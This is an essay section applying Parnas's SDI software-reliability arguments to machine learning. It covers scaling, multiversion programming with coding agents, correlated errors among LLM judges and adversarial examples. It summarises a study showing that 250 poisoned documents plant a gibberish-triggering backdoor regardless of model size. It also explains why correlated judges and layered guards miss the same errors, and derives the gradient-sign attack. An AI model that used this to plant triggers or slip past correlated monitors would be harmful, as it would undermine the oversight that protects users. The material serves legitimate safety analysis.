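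Parnas traced software errors to the way programmers work. They imagine what the computer will do, step by step. Once the program branches or repeats itself, they have to remember every route by which it could have reached a given point and what each stored number means at that moment, and eventually they forget something. There is more to remember if signals from outside can arrive in any order, and if several computers run at once, there is no single sequence to follow.

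Dividing the program into modules helps, because a person can analyse a small module completely. But the modules still interact, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of modules. Ten modules form 45 pairs, while 100 modules form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Adams describes a military message network that worked well enough in routine use but slowed badly in an exercise when more regional centres joined.

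Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. SDI's software would be larger than any before it, and separate teams would keep changing its parts.
2. The possible interactions grow faster than the program, and there is no repetitive structure to simplify them.
3. Past some size, nobody can comprehend the interactions.
4. Nobody should trust, at its first use, a program that nobody comprehends.

Parnas never said at what size the third step takes effect. Smith was also careful here. He warned that a program's complexity is not a linear function of its length, and said only that there was no reason to expect methods that work on small programs to work on huge ones. (He compared settling a quarrel between two people with settling the Middle East.)

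### Counting defects

The obvious way to check the argument is to count errors in programs of different sizes. If the number of errors per thousand lines stays constant, a program ten times as long has ten times as many errors. But Parnas's mechanism suggests that longer programs should also have more errors per thousand lines.

Early data did not support the argument from size, at least for modules. In *Software Errors and Complexity* (1984), Basili and Perricone studied about 90,000 lines of Fortran written for satellite work. The smallest modules had 16 errors per thousand lines and the largest had 6.4. This doesn't mean that long modules are safer, because mistakes at a module's boundary occur in short and long modules alike and so raise the error rate more in short ones. Programmers may also have taken more care over the long ones.

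For whole programs, the evidence on how defect density changes with size is mixed. In 2013 Coverity, a company that sells software for finding defects, published figures for projects it had scanned. Commercial programs of half a million to a million lines had 0.98 defects per thousand lines, while larger ones had 0.66. In open-source projects, the density rose from 0.44 to 0.75 between the same size ranges. These figures include only defects that an automatic scanner can recognise, which probably leaves out most of the interactions Parnas had in mind.

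The evidence available in the 1980s also came from much smaller programs. RADC, the US Air Force's electronics research centre at Rome, New York, analysed 59 projects to find out what affects the number of errors. The projects averaged about 85,000 lines each and totalled just over 5 million, about half the smallest estimate for SDI. Adams reproduces a curve for a million-line military control system. It projects more than 6,000 errors by the time the system reaches 99.9% reliability, after seven and a half years, but it seems to include errors that the programmers would already have found and fixed.

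Repairs may matter more than density. Adams also reports an estimate that removing one error has a 5 to 50% chance of introducing another. If the chance is *q*, getting rid of one original error takes

1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*)

repairs on average. That is 1.05 repairs at 5% and two at 50%, which is tiresome but manageable. At 90% it is ten, and at 100% the debugging never ends. The argument from size would be at its strongest if *q* climbed towards 100% as programs grew, because each repair would then disturb something that the repairer didn't know about. Counts of defects don't settle whether it does.

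In his December *Statement on SDI*, McCarthy proposed a survey of earlier large systems to find what fraction of their failures, delays and extra costs came from software. Until somebody did the survey, he relied on newspaper reports that the space programme had had far fewer software failures than hardware failures. He concluded that there was plenty of room to spend more on software. Newspaper reports are a poor sample, though, and a small share of rocket failures could still be a lot of failures.

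### One huge program or many small ones

After Parnas left the Eastport Study Group, its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) conceded that a program this large would contain errors and warned the SDI office not to expect any single technique to solve the problem. It blamed the contractors' designs, because the contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, for less than 5% of the cost.

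Those designs assumed tight coordination. A magazine had described the shield as a "single organism" that would schedule perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond. The panel replied that an army doesn't pass every soldier's movements through its commander-in-chief. It preferred small battle groups that would act on their own sensor data and send summaries upwards. In its preliminary simulations of the first minutes of an attack, weapon platforms that chose their targets independently needed only about 20% more shots than perfectly coordinated ones to destroy the same number of missiles. Adding weapons to make up the difference would allow simpler software and make testing possible, because engineers could test one group and infer how the rest would behave.

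Parnas answered in his essay *SDI* that the stations would not be independent. They would need each other's data to track objects accurately and to tell warheads from decoys. Each station would have to do all the jobs of the whole system, so its program would run into the original difficulties. Stations would also affect each other without exchanging messages, because destroying one warhead might create noise that hid others, and the failure of one station might overload its neighbours. He added that a collection of communicating programs is mathematically equivalent to a single program.

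The last point is too broad. Two programs that hardly interact are also equivalent to one program, but they are far easier to understand than two that interact constantly. His point about interference is better, because testing one group in isolation would never reveal interference. The Eastport Study Group had itself admitted that some coordination over large areas was worth having, such as preventing too many warheads from reaching any one place, and that only simulation could test it. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz (1986) wrote that the critics Lin and Parnas were each on a "crusade" and were responding to their own concerns instead of the report.

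Still, the panel improved the argument by noting that size does most harm when the parts depend heavily on each other, and that designers have some control over this dependence. A neural network looks very poor by this standard, because almost any parameter can affect almost any answer.

### Lines of code and parameters

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, but these aren't comparable to SDI's 10 million lines of code. Each line of a hand-written program records a decision that somebody could get wrong, whereas nobody chose the values of GPT-3's parameters. The calculation that uses the parameters repeats the same kind of block 96 times, and a competent programmer can write it in a few hundred lines.

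A mistake in a single line can also stop a whole program, whereas a small change to one parameter usually makes no visible difference. So a model with ten times as many parameters doesn't have ten times as many places where a programmer could make a mistake, and nobody had to understand how the parameters interact to produce the model. Parnas's limit on *building* large programs therefore doesn't apply to learned systems.

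Three sets of experiments between 2017 and 2019 showed that models with more parameters than training examples often do well on new data. Statisticians had expected them to do badly because such models can fit every training example exactly, including any that are wrong.

### Larger models that made fewer errors

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one, so the labels could only be memorised. A network with about 1.6 million parameters memorised them all, but did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, without any of the usual precautions against memorising, the same network classified about 86% of new photographs correctly. So a network large enough to memorise all its training data can still learn something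 useful, and its size alone isn't enough to predict which it will do.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, varied the size of the model. As it grew, the error on new examples first fell and then rose, in line with the textbook account. The error peaked when the model was just large enough to fit all the training examples, then fell again as the model grew further. With 4,000 handwritten digits and ten outputs for each, there were 40,000 numbers to fit, and the peak came at about 40,000 parameters.

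In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported the same curve in the modern image recognisers they tested. They trained versions of one network at widths from 1 to 64, often after deliberately making some training labels wrong. The peak was clear with 15% wrong labels and much weaker or absent with clean labels. Near the peak, adding training data could make a model worse.

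A simple case shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a linear model with *p* parameters learns from *n* examples whose answers contain some random noise, and that the inputs are independent and follow the normal distribution. The noise in the training answers then adds this much to the average squared error on new inputs, measured in units of the noise's own variance:

- *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) when *p* is less than *n* − 1;
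- *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1) when *p* is greater than *n* + 1.

For 100 examples, the formulas give:

| Parameters | Error added by noise |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When there are about as many parameters as examples, hardly any setting of the parameters fits every example, and one that does needs extreme values to fit the noise. With many more parameters, many settings fit. Training that starts with every parameter at zero finds the setting with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the noise thinly across the parameters. But small parameters also understate the real pattern, so the total error doesn't necessarily fall.

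These results are no longer very surprising, because later work showed that a suitable penalty on large parameters can remove the peak, and that the number of parameters is a poor measure of the fitted function's complexity. Large language models are mostly in a different situation. Developers usually train them on many more fragments of text than the models have parameters, often 20 or more per parameter, so a model can't memorise all of its training text. Within a family of models trained in the same way, average error on new text has fallen fairly smoothly as models and data have grown together.

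The premise that a bigger system is harder to get right therefore does not hold for the average error of learned systems. But average error can fall while a rare, serious failure remains as likely as before.

### What size still hides

A person reading one line of code a second could get through 10 million lines in about four months. At the same speed, reading the parameters of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, would take more than 400 years. The reader would also learn almost nothing, because a single parameter has no meaning on its own. Researchers can find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable ideas, but these explain only part of what a large model does. The premise that nobody can comprehend the system is therefore much stronger for a language model than it was for SDI.

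Nobody can read all the training text either, so an attacker can hide documents in it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size. They added documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. A hundred such documents did not work reliably, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

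In the experiment, an attacker's 250 documents worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text and the documents made up only 0.00016% of it. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models safer because they learn from more text. The experiment doesn't cover models beyond 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is a crude effect. A subtler effect might need more documents, though it would also be harder to notice.

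Size could also make a system less predictable, even if it made fewer mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same task repeatedly and dividing their errors into bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it is variance.

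Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models tended to err more consistently than smaller ones on easy tasks, but sometimes less consistently on hard ones. The finding about long tasks fits Parnas's argument, since an agent that takes many steps can reach any given point by many routes. The results on size support his argument only partially.

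### The ordinary software around a model

The 1980s argument from size applies almost unchanged to the programs that deliver a language model's answers. A few hundred lines of code define the model itself, but other programs divide the requests among thousands of chips, translate the model's calculations for each type of chip, and choose the next fragment of text from the model's probabilities. People write these programs, or have them written, and different teams change them independently.

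Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) describes three separate bugs that made Claude models' answers worse in August and early September of that year.

The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At the start it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to load balancing then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second bug was a wrong setting on one type of chip, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The third came from a change to the code that selects the next fragment of text. The change exposed a compiler fault that an earlier workaround had concealed. Whether this fault appeared could depend on what ran just before it, or on whether debugging tools were switched on.

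The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so they looked like one confusing decline. Anthropic's tests missed them, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Nothing was wrong with the parameters, and a reviewer could have understood each of the three changes separately. The trouble came from how the changes interacted with the rest of the system, as one would expect from Parnas's account of independently changed parts.

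### Automatic programming

Parnas considered whether computers could write SDI's software. He recalled a 1940s paper on automatic programming, which proposed that a programmer type a short code and let the computer punch the right holes in a paper tape. "Automatic programming", he said, had always meant programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time. He argued that writing instructions that spell out a method is already programming, while instructions that only describe the result usually produce a "woefully inefficient" program.

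The second half of the dilemma no longer holds. Language models can turn a loose description into a program that runs fast enough for ordinary use. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript runtime Bun, reported a port of 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is about 48,700 lines a day, or 1.7 lines every second of an eight-hour day, so the engineer can't have read and understood each line.

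At that rate, 10 million lines would take about seven months. But a port is a favourable case, because the old program already defines most of what the new one must do and engineers can compare the two, whereas SDI had no earlier system to copy. Parnas also observed that people make mistakes in describing results just as they do in describing methods, and faster coding doesn't prevent those mistakes. The SpecBench experiments are also a warning, because the gap between performance on visible and hidden tests could be far wider on long jobs than on short ones.

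The third step of the argument therefore needs to be split in two. Human comprehension once limited both how much working code a team could produce and how much it could vouch for. Machine-written code has largely removed the first limit, but the second remains wherever trust depends on someone having understood the program, and the amount of code that nobody has read is growing quickly. For Sumner's port, engineers can rely on comparisons with the old program instead. They would need other evidence for a new program of the same size, and tests written by the same model that wrote the code would be a weak substitute.

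## Experiments on whether separately built versions fail independently

Engineers who can't establish that one program is reliable enough may hope that several will be more reliable together. In multiversion programming, also called N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, any given pair fails together on one input in a million. With three possible pairs, the vote goes wrong on about three inputs in a million, roughly 300 times less often than a single version.

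Parnas had seen software keep working after component failures only where designers could predict the likely failures from past ones, the failures were unlikely and statistically independent, the system had spare capacity, and late results did no lasting harm. He thought battle management met none of these conditions. An enemy who destroys one station will try to destroy its neighbours too, so their failures would not be independent. The Eastport panel's battle groups would also have shared every software fault if they all ran the same program, a problem that separately written versions were supposed to solve.

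### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using a small missile-defence problem. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal, with instructions not to discuss it with each other.

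Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each program got different tests, because a common set might have filtered out faults the programs shared. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs. Each answer had 241 parts and counted as a failure if any part differed from the answer of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study.

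The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

To see what independence would predict, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the versions' failure rates. The chance that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is 1 minus the combined chance that none fails or exactly one fails. If failures were independent, the observed failure rates would predict about 127 such inputs in a million. Chance would typically move that count up or down by about √127, or 11. The actual count exceeded the prediction by about 100 times that amount, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

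Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of 0° but forgot that it could also be 180°. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not the specification. The shared faults they had analysed all appeared at both universities, so having programmers work at different sites did not prevent them.

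### The dispute with the method's defenders

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics complained of a "casual programming process", classroom programmers, too little testing and too small a problem. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance had been identical.

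Knight and Leveson answered that a count of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. Mistakes that look unrelated, in different parts of two programs, can still make both fail on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) returns to this point. Knight and Leveson also found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the six programs little room to differ.

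The best reply to the complaint about process is a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, it used 20 programs from four universities, a development method close to UCLA's, and a team that included one of their critics. It also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. All of these experiments, though, used short programs written by students.

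The dispute has obscured how modest the 1986 conclusion was. Knight and Leveson's data show that voting helped, and they didn't claim it was useless. Groups of three versions failed at a rate of 40 in a million, about an eighteenth of the rate for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a system more than 30 times as reliable as the real one.

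### Why independent programmers fail together

The programmers in these experiments worked independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained how programs written this way could still fail together.

Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a version by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input *x*. For that one input, two programmers who work separately both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail on an input drawn from the operational profile is therefore the average of θ², written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

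P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never fails on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If two versions failed independently, both would fail together with probability one in a million. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, because an input on which one version fails must be hard, so the other has a one in ten chance of failing too. A majority vote among three versions fails about 2.8 times in 10,000, which is less than a fourfold improvement on a single version.

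The 1986 data fit this account. The published counts imply that two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the average failure rate contributes only about 0.5 of those 13, and the variance contributes the rest.

The formula also shows why assuming independence can't replace very long tests. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence would seem to make joint failures far too rare for any test to check. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. Even a tiny variance would invalidate the calculation, and measuring it would take as long as measuring the failure rate directly.

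Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to teams that use deliberately different methods. If the methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

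In the example, suppose the second method has its own 1% of hard inputs, and a fraction *s* of them are also hard for the first method. The two versions fail together with probability *s* × 0.0001, so they do so less often than independent versions would only if *s* is below 1%, which is a demanding condition. But even if half of the hard inputs are shared, joint failures are half as common as with a single method. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that even when the covariance isn't negative, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. Different methods are therefore worth trying, but nobody should assume in advance that the resulting versions will fail independently.

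### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models have removed the main practical objection to multiversion programming, the cost of writing everything several times. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to coding agents from five vendors and collected 23 programs in each of three languages. They discarded 21 of the 69 for failing the acceptance test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results from a million inputs with the original results.

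| Programs | Expected inputs with two or more failures | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students, Pascal, 1986 | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, as did programs that people wrote in some later studies. But the agents' programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The totals are almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs may have caused the failures in each. The specification has been public for 40 years, though, so the models may have seen it in training, which could make their programs more alike than they would be for a new problem.

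### Errors that language models share

Eckhardt and Lee's formula doesn't depend on how the versions were made, so it applies to trained models too. θ(*x*) is then the chance that a randomly chosen model fails on *x*. There is reason to expect the variance of θ(*x*) across inputs to be large, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, and a misconception common in that text can make all the models fail on the same inputs.

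*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But in a vote, two identical wrong answers beat one right answer, whatever the reason they match.

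Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures were different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models after allowing for agreement by chance. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that the models give to each option.

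Perhaps accurate models share errors only because the questions they still get wrong are the hard ones. Goel and colleagues found just a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, which counts against this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also checked whether difficulty was to blame, using sentences that 100 people had labelled. Nine models from seven families voted on each label. Given their individual error rates, independent voters would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel managed 72%, hardly better than its best member. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the shortfall. (What is hard for people may not be what is hard for models, and θ is about the models.)

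Panels like this one are common, because developers use language models as judges of other models' answers. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth if their errors have an average correlation ρ:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found much the same.

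| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models with various prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to current systems. Its three models come from different companies and were the most accurate judges in the table's last two panels, but their errors were the most closely correlated.

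### Using one model to check another

Each of those three judges was wrong about 8% of the time. If one of them answers a question, another answers it separately, and people look into every disagreement, the errors that get through are the ones both models make. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.6%, of questions. Hossain and colleagues found that the judges erred together 7.7 times as often as that, or on about 5% of questions. The check is still worth having, but it removes only about three errors in eight, compared with more than nine in ten if the errors were independent. The same calculation applies to layered guards around a model, if they tend to miss the same things.

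How well a checker catches planted mistakes can therefore be misleading, because the mistakes that fool it may be different ones. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of model and judge against known right answers. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, since a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

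Disagreement between versions is better evidence than agreement, because it shows that at least one answer is wrong. Some of the earliest users of multiversion programming relied on this. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when two programs gave different results, and an Airbus A310 flap control that disconnected in the same situation. Such designs need a safe state to fall back on, like the railway's red signals, and a missile shield has none in the middle of an attack.

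Diversity among models can also improve a vote. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth only 2.6 effective votes, but their combined vote beat each individual judge. It helps if the added judges are nearly as good as the others. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on a general test and from 2.0 to 3.1 on a safety test. On the general test, where the small models were much weaker, the mixed panel scored 91.5%, slightly below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety test, where the small models were nearly as accurate as the leading ones, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

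Choosing judges that err differently can work better than adding more judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges gave only about two effective votes when they scored each judgment as right or wrong. When they replaced one or two members of small panels of the most accurate judges with lower-ranked models that erred differently, accuracy rose by up to 1.1 percentage points, and a broader measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%.

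A different kind of checker, such as a proof assistant or a test run, comes closer to what Littlewood and Miller had in mind. A proof assistant rejects an invalid step however plausible it looks, and running a program can reveal a failure even if a model has judged the code correct. Neither check depends on the model's training text, but both need a correct statement of what the program should do.

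## Attack experiments and the argument from adaptive opponents

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, inputs that made two or more programs fail together came up by chance about once in 800 trials. An opponent who knew those inputs would have sent only those. SDI would have faced such an opponent, because the Soviet Union controlled how its warheads and decoys would look to a sensor and, as Parnas pointed out, could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle.

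The attacker also had the advantage of moving last. The United States would have to design, build and launch its sensors and weapons years ahead, and the Soviet Union could study them before deciding how to respond. UCS (2000), a Union of Concerned Scientists report on a later American system, also points out that the defence commits first. The United States had itself adapted to Soviet defences. According to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, the Air Force's work on getting missiles past a defence accelerated in 1961, as American intelligence updated its estimates of those defences.

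### Decoys and other countermeasures

In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) listed ways the Soviet Union could counter a defence that attacked its missiles as they rose. It could attack the defence's satellites, disrupt their communications, shield its missiles, use decoys or build missiles that burned out sooner. The large Soviet missiles of the time burned for about five minutes. A faster-burning missile would give the defence less time to hit it and could finish burning inside the atmosphere, where some beam weapons can't reach.

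Decoys were most useful after the missile's engines stopped. There is no air in space to slow a light object, so a balloon and a warhead follow the same path for about 20 minutes. The balloon burns up only on re-entering the atmosphere, and the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* estimates that this leaves the defence 60 to 90 seconds. UCS also covers anti-simulation, in which the attacker makes the warhead look like a decoy, for example by hiding it in a balloon among empty balloons. Even perfect recordings of bare warheads would not have prepared a learned recogniser to identify a warhead disguised in this way.

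The SDI office had a plan that let the defence adapt too. In an example from OTA's 1988 study, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each and half face three, and the defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If the defence picks warheads at random, it saves half of the first group and an eighth of the second, or about 312 targets. If it waits until it knows where the warheads are going and first protects the targets facing the fewest, it saves all 500 in the first group and 166 in the second, or 666 targets.

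So moving second would also have helped the defender, but only if it could tell warheads from decoys. If nine convincing decoys accompany each warhead, the defender needs ten interceptors to be sure of saving a target attacked by one warhead, so 1,000 interceptors save only 100 targets. OTA added that the Soviet Union could counter the plan with warheads that manoeuvred during re-entry.

### Nitze's cost criterion

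The SDI office needed a way to judge whether a defence could keep up with such countermeasures. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to Reagan, proposed one in a Philadelphia speech that the State Department's *Editorial Note* dates to 20 February 1985. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), Nitze required a missile defence to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition means that adding to the defence must cost less than adding enough offence to cancel the improvement.

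Suppose another warhead costs $10 million and adding an interceptor to stop it costs $5 million. The defence passes, because the attacker has to spend twice as much as the defender to get ahead. If a $100,000 decoy can draw off an interceptor, the same defence fails by 50 to 1, although its interceptors work as well as before. Software that could reject the decoy would restore the original ratio, so whether a defence met the criterion depended heavily on whether its software could tell decoys from warheads.

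The SDI office accepted the criterion, but OTA quotes a looser version, in which the defence need only maintain its capabilities "more easily" than an opponent could counter them. It is hard to say what would fail that test. The cost figures were also uncertain. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quotes a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2% as much as the shield. Heritage thought the claim extreme and expected most countermeasures to cost more and work less well than critics said. Both sides had an interest in their answer, and nobody had built the shield or the countermeasures.

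### The attacker's uncertainty

SDI's supporters also had a reply that didn't depend on cost. The Heritage Foundation argued that Soviet planners could not be confident of their attack either, because they could not rehearse it against the real defense, and a decoy that looked convincing on Soviet radar might not on an American infrared sensor. The SDI office similarly intended its first-phase system to keep the Soviet Union from predicting the result of an attack.

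This is a good argument about deterrence, since a general who needs to destroy nearly all of the enemy's missiles in one strike may not risk an attack with an uncertain outcome. But that uncertainty doesn't protect a city once the missiles have been launched, so the argument suits a more modest goal than the one Parnas took from Reagan's speech. OTA reports that the SDI office had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield. The argument also assumes that the attacker can't practise, but attackers of learned systems often can.

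### Continuous functions can hold surprises

Parnas's claim that continuous systems hold "no hidden surprises" failed for the digit reader, because a tiny change to every pixel could reverse its answer. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a learned system gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why such tiny changes can so easily reverse a system's answer.

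Let the gap between the scores of two labels be

*g* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. Changing *x*ᵢ by ε moves the gap by *w*ᵢε in one direction or the other. The attacker raises the inputs whose weights are positive and lowers those whose weights are negative, so that every change pushes the gap the same way. The total shift is

ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = ε*mn*,

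where *m* is the average size of a weight. The limit on each change stays the same as *n* grows, but the shift gets bigger.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. If the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. That changes the odds by a factor of about 365. Changing each input by a single step can therefore turn odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right label into odds of more than 3 to 1 against it.

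Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because they mostly cancel out. If the weights are equal in size and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the typical shift is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. Reversing odds of 100 to 1 takes a shift of 4.6, about 300 times as large. No feasible amount of testing with random noise would find a change that the attacker can calculate in one step.

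Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a program of the same kind as the digit reader. They changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable, and the program got 99.9% of them wrong. A network with more layers got 89.4% wrong, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A similar network trained on digits with random noise still got 86 to 90% of the altered digits wrong.

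In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others reported that altered photographs could fool neural networks. Some of the altered photographs looked identical to the originals, and the same one often fooled networks with different designs or training data. A vote among several networks is therefore weak protection against a deliberate attack.

The formula is exact for the digit reader but not for networks with more layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* suggested that these networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it measured were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear argument is thus at best part of the explanation for deep networks, although the attack based on it works well on them.

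The limit on steepness missing from Parnas's argument is called a Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest number *L* such that changing every input by at most ε never moves the output by more than *L*ε. In the photograph example, *L* is the sum of the absolute weights, or about 1,505. Dividing the lead of 4.6 by *L*, as in the robustness proof for the digit reader, shows that the label cannot change while ε is below about 0.003. Continuity alone guarantees that some such bound on ε exists but doesn't give its size.

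Engineers can get an upper limit on *L* for a layered network by multiplying the limits for its layers. But if each of ten layers can triple a difference, the product is 59,049, which may be far above the true value. A small limit would justify Parnas's confidence that small changes have small effects, but a large one doesn't settle whether they do.

### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

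The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Researchers proposed many other defences over the next few years, but often tested them with attacks designed for undefended networks. An adaptive opponent, who studies a defence and designs an attack to defeat it, would succeed more often than those attacks did.

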